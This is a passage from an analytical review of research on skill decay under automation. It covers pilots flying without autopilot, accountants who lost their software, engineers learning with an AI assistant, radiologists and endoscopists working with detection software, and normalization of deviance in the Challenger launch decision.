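The losses that Arthur and colleagues found do not grow steadily over time. People lost more after a one-week gap than after two or three months, presumably because the studies of short and long gaps used different tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later analysis of 111 results, found a smaller average loss (−0.38) and again no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. Much of the early loss in the 1998 analysis may have been forgotten knowledge, since Tatel found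 hardly any loss within a week.

Arthur and colleagues also make the loss after a year sound smaller than it is. In their discussion, they give it as a d of −1.4 instead of the −1.27 in their results, and conclude that the average participant was performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level. A d of −1.4 means that the average participant did worse than about 92 per cent of the group had done just after training.

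Arthur and colleagues also found larger losses on cognitive tasks such as problem solving (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and much larger losses in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). These comparisons combine short and long periods without practice. In addition, 87 per cent of the cognitive results measured accuracy, compared with 72 per cent of the physical ones, so part of the difference between the two types of task may come from what the researchers measured. If the result for speed is right, someone who returns to a task after a long break may work at almost her usual pace while making many more mistakes. An employer who judged her by her pace would then overestimate how much skill she had kept.

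*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's research, draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates how much people lose with each month of disuse. In Tatel's model, the loss of accuracy after t months, in standard deviations, is roughly

L = 0.25 + 0.08t

Training had raised accuracy by about 1.49 standard deviations on average, so people lose half of that gain after about six and a half months. Losing half the gain takes 13 months for speed and 11 months for measures that combine speed and accuracy.

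This straight line can't continue for long, because at two years it predicts a loss of about 2.1 standard deviations, which is more than people had gained from training. Only 14 of the 493 gaps that Tatel analysed were longer than a year, so his model is a poor guide to skill loss after ten years of automation.

Professionals may also lose skill more slowly than the model predicts. Tatel found that accuracy declined 0.11 standard deviations a month more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and 0.06 more slowly if people could occasionally perform the task. Most people in such studies had only recently learnt the skill, whereas an airline pilot has practised for thousands of hours and still uses some of her skills on every flight. On the other hand, a pilot who has to take over in an emergency may get only one attempt, and Tatel warns that people relearn a skill while researchers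 are testing it, so scores from later attempts can hide how much they had lost.

### Flying by hand and keeping track of the flight

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. American rules on how long pilots may go without flying still reflect this difference.

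Many airlines let pilots of automated aircraft switch the automation off occasionally for practice, and their procedures require pilots to check it, for instance by estimating for themselves when the aircraft should begin its descent. To find out whether this was enough to preserve pilots' skills, Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

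The pilots flew by hand fairly well. With the autopilot on, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed during the arrival in 4 of 48 cases. Without the autopilot, they did so in 11 of 48 cases with the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and in 7 of 48 with only the basic instruments. These differences were not statistically significant.

Lack of practice does not fully explain the pilots' speed errors. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. Yet 11 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised hand-flying with the flight director, and only two said they practised without it. Similar errors during the arrival led Casner and colleagues to suspect that some pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle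 behaves without the autopilot.

The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and steers the aircraft from one point to the next. They had to use radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learnt early in their careers but no longer practised. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven missed the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers counted.

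The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work."

The researchers also made three instruments or instrument systems fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up:

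| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Flew off course or near a stall | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Faulty heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All speed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

All five pilots who did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others left their assigned altitude. When the speed readings failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised such problems in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

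Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots who lost the most skill had stopped following what the automation was doing. About every two minutes during the simulator flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (r = 0.76). But with only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. That correlation could also reflect distraction on the day rather than lost skill, because a pilot whose mind wanders in the simulator may navigate badly.

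This study tested one group of pilots once. Nobody had measured how well they navigated by radio beacon when they were young, so some may never have been good at it. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the hand-flying tasks, in which case pilots would have made more errors on them even if their skills had not faded. The strongest evidence that thinking skills fade faster is the 1971 experiment, which tested the same people before and after a break and also suggested that they do.

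### Recent practice and long experience

If disuse erodes hand-flying skill, pilots who fly by hand more often should do it better. Ebbatson tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). In a simulator, the pilots followed a radio beam towards the runway in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. They then had to abandon the landing because they could not see the runway.

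The pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month, with an average of three. Those who had flown more kept a steadier speed on the approach (r = −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). Recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steady their speed was. Total flying hours did not significantly predict any measure of performance. Pilots who had spent more of their careers on less automated aircraft moved the controls differently, but did not hold their speed or course significantly better.

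Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 70 measures of performance, so chance might have produced three or four apparently significant results. He found 12, and the result for speed was among the strongest. He probably also underestimated how much pilots differ, because all of them had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator. They were therefore freshly practised, and none were pilots whose flying was unacceptable. An examiner still rated 22 per cent of them as tolerable but weak.

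It is less certain that practice causes the difference in skill, because pilots can often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, and those who fly well may choose to do it more often. Most of the pilots (77 per cent) said that their own ability had deteriorated from operating a highly automated aircraft. This is evidence that the belief is widespread, but the pilots had no earlier test results to compare themselves with.

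Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared pilots on long-haul and short-haul fleets, which reduced the effect of pilots choosing how much to practise. Short-haul pilots made 16 or 17 landings a month and long-haul pilots only two or three, regardless of how much they enjoyed flying by hand. The researchers randomly selected 126 airline captains and first officers and had them fly a manual approach on basic instruments in a simulator. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the approach path. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school or total flying experience did. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, also compared groups with contrasting amounts of practice and training. In their study, 57 Airbus pilots flew a 45-minute approach and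 landing.

Long-haul pilots may still differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly or how tired they are. *Flying the Needles* attributes the erosion of skill to automation in its subtitle, but the study didn't compare automated aircraft with manual ones. Long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are long, and they would get less landing practice even if they flew every hour by hand. The result is good evidence that pilots who practise less fly less precisely, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from automation.

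All these studies of airline pilots compared people or tasks at one time, and none retested the same pilots after more years of automated flying. The 1971 experiment did follow people over time, but only for four months in which they did not fly. Nobody can therefore tell from these studies how much skill a pilot loses with each year on an automated aircraft. However, recent practice mattered more than career experience, which suggests that a long career protects skill less than many employers might assume. For example, a hospital that relies on a pharmacist with 30 years' experience to check its software should ask when she last worked without it.

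### What investigators attributed to lost skill

People often cite two crashes as proof that automation has made pilots forget how to fly. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

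The French investigation bureau, the BEA, listed the crew's inappropriate control movements and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes in its final report of 2012. In explaining these errors, it noted that the copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. They also had little opportunity to learn these skills at work, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot. The BEA's explanation is therefore closer to never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, than to skill decay.

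The crew's difficulty was not unusual. When Casner and colleagues gave their pilots false speed readings, 15 of the 16 came close to a stall. At the first stall warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five increased the thrust. The pilots were experienced and knew they were in an experiment.

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 while landing at San Francisco in 2013 gives somewhat more support to concerns about lack of practice. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating the automatic speed control, monitoring the speed inadequately and abandoning the landing too late. It named the complexity of the automation, inadequate training in visual approaches and fatigue as contributing factors. It also concluded that more hand-flying might have helped the pilot to notice the falling speed and add power. This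 implies that he had too little practice, but the investigators did not show that his skills had declined.

In a less famous accident, British investigators did judge the pilot's manual flying skill inadequate and name it as a major factor. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave no guidance to descend. When they noticed, they switched the flight director off and continued on basic instruments. The pilot could not stabilise the aircraft, let it become too slow, and struck the tail on the runway. However, his skill may have been inadequate from the start rather than eroded by disuse.

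As Strauch conceded, flying became far safer while cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–87 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Automation was only one cause, since engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training also improved. But the drop in risk makes it hard to argue that any loss of pilots' skill has outweighed the gains in safety.

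Automation can lower the accident rate even while pilots lose skill. Suppose pilots of an older aircraft face a dangerous situation once in 1,000 flights and fail to recover from 1 per cent of them, so they crash once in 100,000 flights. Automation then cuts dangerous situations to one in 100,000 flights, but the pilots, now out of practice, fail to recover from 10 per cent of them, so they crash once in a million flights. Flying has become ten times safer, even though the pilots are ten times more likely to fail in a dangerous situation. If they had kept their old skill, they would crash only once in ten million flights. An airline therefore can't tell from its accident rate alone whether its pilots have lost skill, or how many of the remaining accidents better practice would prevent.

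### Accountants who had to work without their software

Outside aviation, employers rarely switch off an automated system to see what their staff can still do. In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published a study of a company whose accountants lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade. The system was conventional software, not AI. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the study found the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

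This case fits the definition of skill decay more closely than the crashes do, because the accountants had forgotten how to do tasks rather than just done them badly under pressure. It also involves office work, which is closer than flying to a pharmacist's or programmer's job. But one group of accountants can't show how common such losses are or how quickly they develop. A department can also replace some of its staff in ten years, and the newer accountants may never have done the work by hand, so a study of such a department has to separate people who forgot from people who never learnt.

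The software also masked the accountants' loss of skill until someone tested them without it. Pilots at least have to land in a simulator from time to time, which can reveal a similar loss.

### Engineers who learnt less with AI

The clearest experiment on AI and skill so far concerns learning. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions. The researchers randomly chose half to use an AI assistant as well, then quizzed everyone on what they had learnt. According to Lenharo, the engineers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. Those with AI did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

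The engineers with AI ended the session knowing less than they would have known without it. Some reports treat this as evidence that AI makes programmers lose their skills, but the trial did not measure any loss. The quiz covered what the engineers had just had a chance to learn, and nobody had tested them on it beforehand.

The trial is stronger evidence of poor learning than any of the pilot studies is of skill decay, because random assignment means that the engineers with AI were not simply weaker or less interested to begin with. But it covered only one task, and the engineers took the quiz straight afterwards. Those with AI might have caught up the next time they used the same code, or fallen further behind if they had kept delegating. Poor learning in one session would lead to never-skilling only if it continued throughout someone's training.

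The weakness in finding errors is the most worrying part of the result for anyone who plans to use these engineers as reviewers. An engineer who cannot write a program from memory can look up how to do it, but she has no reason to look anything up if she cannot see that a finished program is wrong.

The most reassuring result about pilots may also depend on how well they first learned to fly by hand. Casner and colleagues found that pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill, but all 16 had trained extensively in flying by hand on basic instruments before relying on automation. They warn that the findings may no longer hold if flight schools put less emphasis on these skills. A pilot who never mastered hand-flying has much less skill to retain, so her airline could not assume that she would do as well as these 16 after years on autopilot.

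## Radiologists and endoscopists who work with computer-aided detection

Doctors who use software to help them look for cancer often examine other patients without it, so researchers can study both the errors doctors make with the software and how well they work alone. The two need not change together. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it may still have the skill to find a similar one easily when the software is off. Another may do excellent work with the software for years but lose some of her own skill, so that she finds fewer tumours without it than she used to.

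### How the software marks suspicious spots

Detection software scores each part of an image by how much it resembles the target disease, and marks any part that scores above a threshold. On a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, the mark is a symbol or outline. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist draws a camera back through the large bowel, and the software puts a box around suspicious growths on the live video. In both cases the doctor decides what the mark means.

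Lowering the software's threshold, like lowering a human watcher's criterion, catches more disease but also marks more healthy tissue. Early mammography software marked a great deal. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested one program on 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a mammogram had seemed clear. The software marked the site of 16 of these cancers, but it also marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. If five of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, software like this would mark the films of more than 800 of the 995 healthy women.

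Nineteen radiologists read the cases with and without the marks. With the marks, they identified 42 per cent of the cancers instead of 32 per cent, but would also have recalled 24 per cent of the healthy women for more tests instead of 17 per cent.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection software before anyone knew how it would affect routine screening. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, regulators approved it in 1998, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 clinics used it for 74 per cent of mammograms.

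The large studies of computer-aided detection in mammography had disappointing results. For *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton and colleagues followed 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them introduced the software. There, specificity (the share of women without cancer whose result is clear) fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent. Sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but chance could explain that rise. In 2011, Fenton's group published a larger study of 1.6 million mammograms and again found more false alarms and no clear gain in sensitivity.

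In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied newer, digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with the software and 87.3 per cent without it. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with it, although the uncertainty was large (odds ratio 0.53, 95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.97). These results are now out of date because the programs were much weaker than today's AI.

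Clinic records like these don't show whether radiologists missed the same cancers as the software. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*. Twenty mammogram readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and another 19 judged the same cases without them. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had handled wrongly. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that it had failed to mark.

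The result suggests that some readers took a missing mark to mean that there was no cancer, an omission error typical of automation bias. If they had used the marks only as extra hints, they would have found as many unmarked cancers as readers without the marks. Such errors would be less common in a clinic, where the software would fail far less often than it did in the experiment.

Computer-aided detection may mainly harm the performance of the best readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo et al., 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without software. For the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancer from healthy tissue, the software raised sensitivity to the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity to the harder cancers by 14.5 points. Skilled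 readers have more to lose on hard cases because they are more likely to find, unaided, a cancer that the software fails to mark. The second group had only six readers, but the result shows how an average effect close to zero can hide both help and harm.

Experience helps when the software gives an explicit wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggested ratings were wrong.

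| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to prefer experienced reviewers. The very experienced radiologists were about twice as likely as the others to rate a case correctly when the suggestion was wrong, but they still did so in fewer than half of those cases.

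### What current AI does for breast screening

Screening software is now much better, and a large Swedish trial called MASAI has tested it in practice. In ordinary screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

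The latest results cover 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. This difference could be due to chance, so the trial shows that screening with AI was no worse by this measure, but not that it was better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also reports a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and a specificity of 98.5 per cent in both groups.

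Interval cancers are a good check on whether radiologists overlook cancers the software doesn't mark. If the radiologists had missed many more unmarked cancers than before, those cancers should have caused symptoms in the following two years. The radiologists may still have missed some unmarked cancers that they would have found without AI, but the extra cancers found with AI at least made up for those misses.

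The trial compared two ways of organising screening and did not test how well the radiologists could read mammograms on their own afterwards. Many of them presumably learnt to do this without AI, so Bainbridge's concern about the next generation applies here too.

### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence that doctors get worse without the software comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The usual measure of a doctor's colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

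Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

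The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for 27.6 years on average. Their detection rate in the 1,443 examinations without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5).

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
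| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). It occurred at all four centres, and of the 15 endoscopists with enough examinations to compare, only four improved.

The drop in detection seems to have been in less dangerous growths. The doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out that the doctors were finding fewer advanced lesions.

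### Other explanations for the Polish result

A detection rate measures skill only indirectly, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. If fewer patients have adenomas, the rate falls even when the doctors examine them as well as ever. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked without AI throughout the same months. If such a group's rate had fallen by four points, AI could account for only about two points of the six-point drop.

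Some things besides AI changed. The median age of patients fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the adenoma detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should raise it. Age alone probably explains little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones, so a six-point drop in the share of older patients would have lowered the overall rate by only about 1.2 points. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not adjust for it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, therefore considers differences between the patients a major concern.

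The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for patients on waiting lists. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, a newspaper article on the study, raises the possibility that busier doctors paid less attention to each patient. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than this increase suggests. A greater concern is that the suspension may have changed the mix of patients, because people who would otherwise have waited longer may have had less urgent symptoms.

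Staff might also have chosen which patients to book on days with AI. Zhou points out that the paper does not make clear whether every patient in the later group without AI was allocated at random. But such selection cannot explain the whole fall, because the detection rate among all 1,382 later patients, with and without AI, was 24.0 per cent, still 4.5 points below the earlier rate. Either something lowered detection on both kinds of day, or the doctors had become worse and the software only partly made up for it.

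The fall was also uneven, at 12.1 points in the centre with the highest starting rate and 15.1 points among the five women endoscopists, who had found adenomas in 37.5 per cent of patients before AI. Among the 14 men it was 2.9 points, which chance could explain. Groups with unusually high results tend to score closer to the average the next time, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the centres. This can explain why the best groups fell furthest, but it explains the overall fall only if the whole study began during an unusually good three months.

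### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Skills decay from disuse, and these doctors still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. In that period, each endoscopist did an average of only 39 colonoscopies with AI, not counting those in the excluded early weeks and in screening. It would be surprising if so little help erased a fifth of the detection rate that doctors had built up over almost 28 years.

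It is more plausible that the endoscopists changed how they examined patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved over less of the colonoscopy image when software was marking growths. If endoscopists kept this habit when working without AI, they would search less of the bowel wall, even though they could still recognise an adenoma. But Troya's experiment measured eye movements with the software on, so it does not show that the habit persists once the software is off.

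*Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news article on Centrum.cz, relays an interview in which Romańczyk said the Polish team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined differently. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have been a useful clue. They also had not established whether the fall was reversible.

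If doctors miss more adenomas on days without AI, a hospital needs to know why before it can choose a remedy. If they are searching too quickly, a minimum inspection time might restore detection within a week, but a doctor who no longer recognises flat growths needs retraining.

### The published letters and the reply

In one of three letters the journal later printed about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be reallocating their skills instead of losing them. With software detecting growths, an endoscopist might focus less on each video frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The letter's writers see this as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately.

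This is possible, but the Polish data contain little sign of a benefit elsewhere. If the endoscopists had shifted their attention to more important growths, they should have found more advanced adenomas, but the number they found did not change.

Levartovsky and Kopylov worried more about sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. The Polish study's detection rate excluded these, so it could have understated the problem. A third letter, by Lam, discussed less experienced endoscopists, whom the study did not include.

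In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for serrated lesions and that trainees needed their own trials. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials that deal carefully with control groups and the passage of time. Much of the news coverage claimed more for the study than they did. They also cited *Flying the Needles* as evidence that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills, which is a stronger claim than its comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots can support.

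### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill after endoscopists used AI. The 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, each working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

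| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

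The result for the experienced group is the relevant comparison with the Polish study, and the two conflict less than they seem to. The group's odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A simple test of whether the Norwegian and Polish odds ratios differ gives a p value of about 0.07, so chance could account for the gap. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so a loss confined to small adenomas would not have shown up.

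The experienced Norwegians may also never have become dependent on AI, because it did not improve their detection even when it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them were averse to using it, so they may have ignored the boxes it drew.

An unchanged result could still mean that the less experienced doctors learned less than they would have without AI, since about 17 months passed between their first and last sets of colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Like the Polish study, the trial had no group that never used AI.

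Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still switching between AI and no AI when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital where half of the endoscopy rooms had AI from 2021 to 2023. Its 53 endoscopists worked both with and without the software for three years, yet their adenoma detection without it did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before AI arrived improved in the rooms without it, although regression to the mean would have lowered their rates. The other endoscopists' rates did not change significantly.

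Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which may have masked some harm from AI. The researchers also matched similar patients afterwards instead of assigning patients to rooms at random. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the study, notes that some of the researchers had developed the software. It also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when every doctor in that study was experienced.

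Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more alarming conclusion from the Japanese data. They noted that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI, and suggested that the software distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. Doctors would be making this error while using the software, which is different from losing the ability to work without it.

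The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) includes figures that weaken this argument. Doctors found 16 invasive cancers with AI and 31 without, which the reply gives as 0.7 and 1.8 per cent. But each group had 2,356 patients, and 31 is only 1.3 per cent of 2,356. The percentages fit much better as shares of all the growths found, and AI increases that total by finding more small ones, which lowers the percentage that are cancers. The counts of high-grade adenomas were nearly the same, 72 with AI and 79 without. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, but these cancers were about 2 centimetres across on average, and doctors seem unlikely to have overlooked so many of that size. The researchers think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some unmeasured way.

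### Following the same doctors for years

The Japanese study followed endoscopists for three years, the longest of these follow-ups, and the Norwegian trial followed most of its doctors for about one to two years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning in clinical work generally, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. The mammography experiments cannot show whether radiologists lose skill over time, because they tested them on a limited set of cases, mostly with the software on.

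None of the three colonoscopy studies tested real disuse either, since their endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI or used it for a limited period. Doctors elsewhere are getting closer to disuse. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2026 report *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

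Researchers could test endoscopists every year on recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already identified the growths. Every doctor would see the same cases, so changes in patients could not affect the results, and researchers could track both where each doctor looked and whether they recognised what they saw. Clinics would also need to start using AI on staggered dates, as Wang and Baiocchi recommend. Because the doctors would know they were being tested, they might search harder than usual, so researchers would also need to record inspection times on ordinary days without AI.

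## Normalization of deviance and practical drift in review routines

Retesting the same doctors every year would show whether they had lost skill, but not whether their hospital had relaxed its rules. An endoscopist can keep her skill while her employer halves the time she has for each patient. A colleague who still follows the old routine may notice when one person checks less, but no such colleague is left once the whole department has relaxed it. Diane Vaughan, Scott Snook and Jens Rasmussen explained this kind of change in different ways.

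### Vaughan and the shuttle's O-rings

Vaughan, a sociologist, developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of its booster rockets, the second as a backup in case hot gas got past the first. Both O-rings in one joint failed, the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

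NASA had known about the problem with the booster joint for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had not accepted the implications of early tests of the joint, and that NASA had not accepted its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable. The engineers at first expected no damage to the O-rings in flight. When gas eroded one on the second mission, in 1981, they studied the damage, concluded that the ring could have lost more material and still sealed, and accepted the risk.

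In Vaughan's account, the same cycle then repeated. Engineers saw a sign of danger and officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched again. They now compared new damage with damage that earlier flights had survived, instead of with the original expectation of no damage, so the amount they would accept grew a little each time.

NASA recorded these decisions openly. In December 1982 it classed the joint as Criticality 1, which meant that the joint had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. According to the Presidential Commission, such a part could fly only with a waiver, and NASA granted one. In July 1985, after the first ring in a joint had failed on one flight and gas had eroded the second, NASA placed a constraint on further launches, then waived it flight by flight. That month the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers,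 in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the mistakenly accepted position had been "to fly without fear of failure".

The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Instead of showing that the joint was safe, as they had once needed to, engineers now had to prove that it was dangerous.

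The commission accused NASA of minimising the problem in briefings. Vaughan was more sympathetic, writing that the analyses and successful flights had convinced engineers and managers that it was safe to fly, so nobody was playing "Russian roulette" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book, she found no broken rules. If she is right, an auditor looking only for violations would have missed the problem, because the rules allowed the waivers.

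### Snook and the two Black Hawks

In practical drift, people gradually stop following a written rule while the rule itself stays the same. Snook, a US Army officer, described this in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of an accident in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters there, killing all 26 people on board.

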